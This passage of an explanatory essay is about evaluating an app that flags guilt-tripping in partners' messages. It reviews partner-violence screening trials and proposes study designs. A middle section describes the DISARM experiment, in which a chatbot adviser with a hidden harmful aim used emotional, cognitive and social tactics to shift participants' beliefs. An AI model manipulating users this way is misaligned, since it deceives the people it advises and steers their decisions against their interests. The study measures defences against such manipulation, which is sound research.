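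Average quality of life could hide a benefit, because most of these women probably didn't have a violent partner. If 15% did, and screening raised their scores by three points out of 100, the average for the whole group would rise by less than half a point. The trial could easily have missed that, but it also found no sign that screening reduced further violence.

Cochrane's *Screening women for intimate partner violence in healthcare settings*, a 2015 review of 13 trials, found the same gap between detection and benefit. Screening nearly tripled the odds that a clinician would identify an abused woman. Only two of the trials measured later violence, and neither found a reduction. No trial reported harm, but only one looked for it as late as three months after screening. Some newer research still measures only detection. Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record–Based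 Screening for Intimate Partner Violence*, replaced spoken questions with a private questionnaire on the examination-room computer, and the share of patients identified rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. This is an improvement in detection, but it doesn't show that those patients became safer.

Official bodies disagree about whether to screen women for abuse. In June 2025, the US Task Force recommended that clinicians screen women of reproductive age, including those who are pregnant or have recently given birth. The review behind this decision covered 35 studies (summarised in HealthDay, 2025). Three compared screening with no screening over three to 18 months and found no significant benefit. The Task Force therefore relied on two separate findings, that questionnaires can identify abused women and that sustained support can reduce violence against pregnant women and new mothers. In one trial, counselling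 over several sessions roughly halved the odds of further violence among 306 women who had screened positive. The Task Force assumed that similar support would also help women who weren't pregnant.

The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC) wanted more direct evidence. UK NSC's *Screening for intimate partner violence* (2026) notes that most studies had measured detection and referral, and that the only one that reported whether violence fell found no significant effect. In April 2026 the committee decided not to recommend screening and archived the topic, according to UK NSC's *Partner violence*. Since 2013, the World Health Organization (WHO) has advised against asking all women about partner violence at every healthcare visit, as recorded in BIGG-REC, a database of guidelines. WHO is now updating that guidance and published *Call for input from victim-survivors of violence against women*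 in January 2026.

The American argument is reasonable for a clinic that can offer months of support, but the developer of Nora's tool can't use it, because an app that shows a flag and a helpline number is more like the brief interventions that generally failed.

However, the screening trials may underestimate what a result could do for someone like Nora. They tested women who had no particular reason to ask, whereas she already suspects something. *Exploring the uptake and framing of research evidence on universal screening* describes an editorial published with MacMillan's trial, which recommended "case-finding" (asking women who show signs of abuse) until screening had been shown to help. Nora has more in common with those women than with the typical patient in a waiting room.

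### DISARM and the value of accurate warnings

A warning about a chatbot can have a large effect, at least for half an hour. Smith and colleagues tested DISARM, their interface for exposing an AI adviser's tactics, in an experiment with 488 participants. Participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100, and chose a topic from among those they were least sure about. They then exchanged at least seven messages with the adviser, whose harmful hidden aim depended on the topic. For example, the adviser might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

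In the trial, 250 people were randomly assigned to an ordinary chat and 238 to DISARM. After the chatbot adviser's third reply, the DISARM group saw a notice that the adviser could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic and the hidden motive.

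Beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the adviser's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the warnings didn't simply leave people unsure of everything. People with warnings were also less inclined to act on the advice (3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.2). They argued about the adviser's motives in only 4.6% of their messages and didn't push back at all in 40.5%.

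These warnings came from the adviser's own plan for each reply, not from a detector. Smith and colleagues had tried to do without the plan. Two of them labelled 100 replies but agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.352 to 0.486). A language model's agreement with their labels was only slightly better than chance (0.010 to 0.106), so they gave up on it. Human labels this inconsistent might have lowered even a good classifier's score, but probably not to near chance.

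The experiment therefore tests accurate warnings, so the 78% can't be credited to a tool that has to identify the tactics from the text. Warnings from a real detector can also change behaviour, as the immediate warnings did in the AI Watchdog study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues.

Every participant in the DISARM experiment faced a manipulative adviser, so the experiment did not measure the harm from false warnings. A program that printed "this chatbot may be manipulating you" under every reply might have done just as well. With an honest adviser, the same program could put people off good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study of live monitoring in which mistaken alerts steered people away from accurate content. When manipulation is rare, false warnings can outnumber correct ones, so the effects of both matter.

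The tool may also have made participants less trusting of AI in general. After the researchers told everyone about the manipulation at the end, belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 7 in the DISARM group, but hardly changed in the other. That could be sensible caution or unfair suspicion of honest assistants. The experiment lasted a single session, so nobody knows whether the protection would last a week.

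### A study plan for Nora's tool

An evaluator could fill these gaps with two experiments, one on invented messages and one on users' own messages. She should first write down exactly what the tool is supposed to achieve, because a claim like "it helps people in difficult relationships" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, six months after using the tool, adults who were worried about a partner's messages have a better quality of life and are no more afraid of their partner than similar adults who read a leaflet instead. She shouldn't use users' certainty as the main outcome, because a confident wrong answer can also make people certain.

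**Invented messages.** Volunteers read 20 short exchanges in which a friend wants a lift or a colleague wants to swap a shift. Half contain a guilt trip and half an honest request, and independent readers have checked them against the tool's definition. Chance decides whether a volunteer sees no warnings, correct warnings, deliberately wrong ones or the tool's real output. The wrong version flags the honest requests and clears the guilt trips. Volunteers say how much they trust each sender and whether they would agree to the request. The results might look like this:

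| Warnings | Agree to a guilt trip | Agree to an honest request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% |
| Correct | 45% | 70% |
| Deliberately wrong | 60% | 50% |

In this example, a correct flag stops 15 people in 100 from giving in to a guilt trip, and a false flag makes 20 in 100 turn down an honest friend. Suppose the tool has 88% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, as in the earlier examples, and that giving in is as bad as turning down an honest friend. If *p* is the share of requests that are guilt trips, the tool's flags do more good than harm when 0.88 × 15*p* > 0.10 × 20(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 13%.

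People may soon notice that a tool is always wrong and start to ignore it, so the evaluator should analyse the first few warnings separately. Only the group that sees the tool's real output tests the detector itself, including its mistakes.

In a trial that uses people's own messages, the evaluator recruits people as they download the tool, since paid survey-takers may have no worries about their partners. A trained adviser speaks to each person first. Anyone in immediate danger gets help and is left out of the trial, so the results won't apply to the users most at risk.

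Every participant writes an account of the relationship before learning which group they are in. One group then gets the tool's results, another gets a leaflet about guilt-tripping with a list of helplines, and a third gets nothing more until the trial ends. If the leaflet works as well as the tool, the tool's analysis of the messages has added nothing. Nobody in this trial gets a deliberately wrong result.

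After one week, six months and 18 months, the evaluator asks participants about their quality of life, fear, trust in their partner and trust in their own judgement. She also records decisions, such as confiding in a friend or moving out, and later asks whether participants regret them. Interviewers shouldn't know who had the tool. She compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, including people who never opened their results, because those who open them may differ from those who don't.

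A trial needs answers from about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as small as the one in MacMillan's trial, about 0.2 standard deviations. If researchers lost touch with 42% of participants, they would have to recruit about 680 per group. Even then the results could be misleading, because the people they lose touch with may be those whose partners found the app.

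Evaluators can reuse some safety questions from earlier trials. The Task Force describes one trial that asked women whether the screening questions had made their home life more or less difficult. A counselling trial asked women whose partners knew about the study whether their partner had become angry or restricted their freedom. The evaluator should agree with each participant on a safe way to contact them, because a partner may read their phone. An independent committee should see reports of harm as they arrive and have the power to stop the trial.

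A trial of this size cannot show that serious harm is rare enough. Even if none of 390 people with the tool comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 130, or about 770 people among 100,000 users.

### Is it ethical to give wrong warnings?

The argument for including a group that receives false warnings is that users will get them anyway once the tool is on sale, about people they love and with nobody to correct them. Without this group, the developer can measure the effects of correct warnings but has to guess how much harm false ones do.

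The objection is that people who have just learned to see a guilt trip in an honest request might become suspicious of their own friends, and telling them the truth afterwards may not undo this. A tool that calls an obvious guilt trip harmless could also hurt someone with a controlling partner, even when the characters are invented.

These risks seem acceptable if the material is as mild as a request for a lift, volunteers know in advance that some warnings may be wrong, and the evaluator goes through every wrong warning with them before they leave. However, volunteers who expect mistakes will probably trust the warnings less, and the experiment will then underestimate the harm. The evaluator should also ask volunteers a few weeks later whether any suspicion has lingered.

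Deliberately giving Nora a wrong result about Ben would be indefensible, because she might leave him before anyone corrected it. The experiment in which users rate swapped reports needs care for the same reason. A safer way to study flags in real relationships is to use messages on which trained readers are evenly split. The evaluator could randomly show the user either "some readers would call this guilt-tripping" or "some readers would not". Both statements are true, so nobody is deceived, but the evaluator learns only about borderline messages and mild wording.

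### Checks after release

A trial tests one version of a tool, but the version people use may be different by the time the results come out, because the company behind the tool's language model can update the model overnight. The developer should therefore keep a few hundred labelled messages out of training and run them through the tool after every update.

Suppose an update changes the verdict on 30 of 300 messages. Eight of the new verdicts agree with the readers where the old ones didn't, and 22 disagree where the old ones agreed. Overall agreement has dropped by less than five percentage points, but if the update had made the tool neither better nor worse, a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time. The developer should therefore hold the update back.

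A fixed set of messages can't reveal changes in how people write. Teenagers may start to use "it's fine" as a joke, and manipulative partners may learn which phrases trigger the tool. Every few months, the developer needs to collect new messages, with users' permission, and have new readers label them. It should also track the share of users who get a flag. If that share jumps from 30% to 40% on the day of an update, the cause is probably a change in the model, not in the couples' behavior. A slow rise over a year could come from new slang, different users or more manipulation, and telling these apart requires new labels.

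The tool's effect on users can fade even if its accuracy doesn't. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings, though varying how the warnings look slows this down. By June, Nora may swipe away a flag that made her stop and think in March. The developer could repeat the leaflet comparison each year with a small random group of new users, and should run another full trial before selling the tool to a different kind of customer, such as employers.
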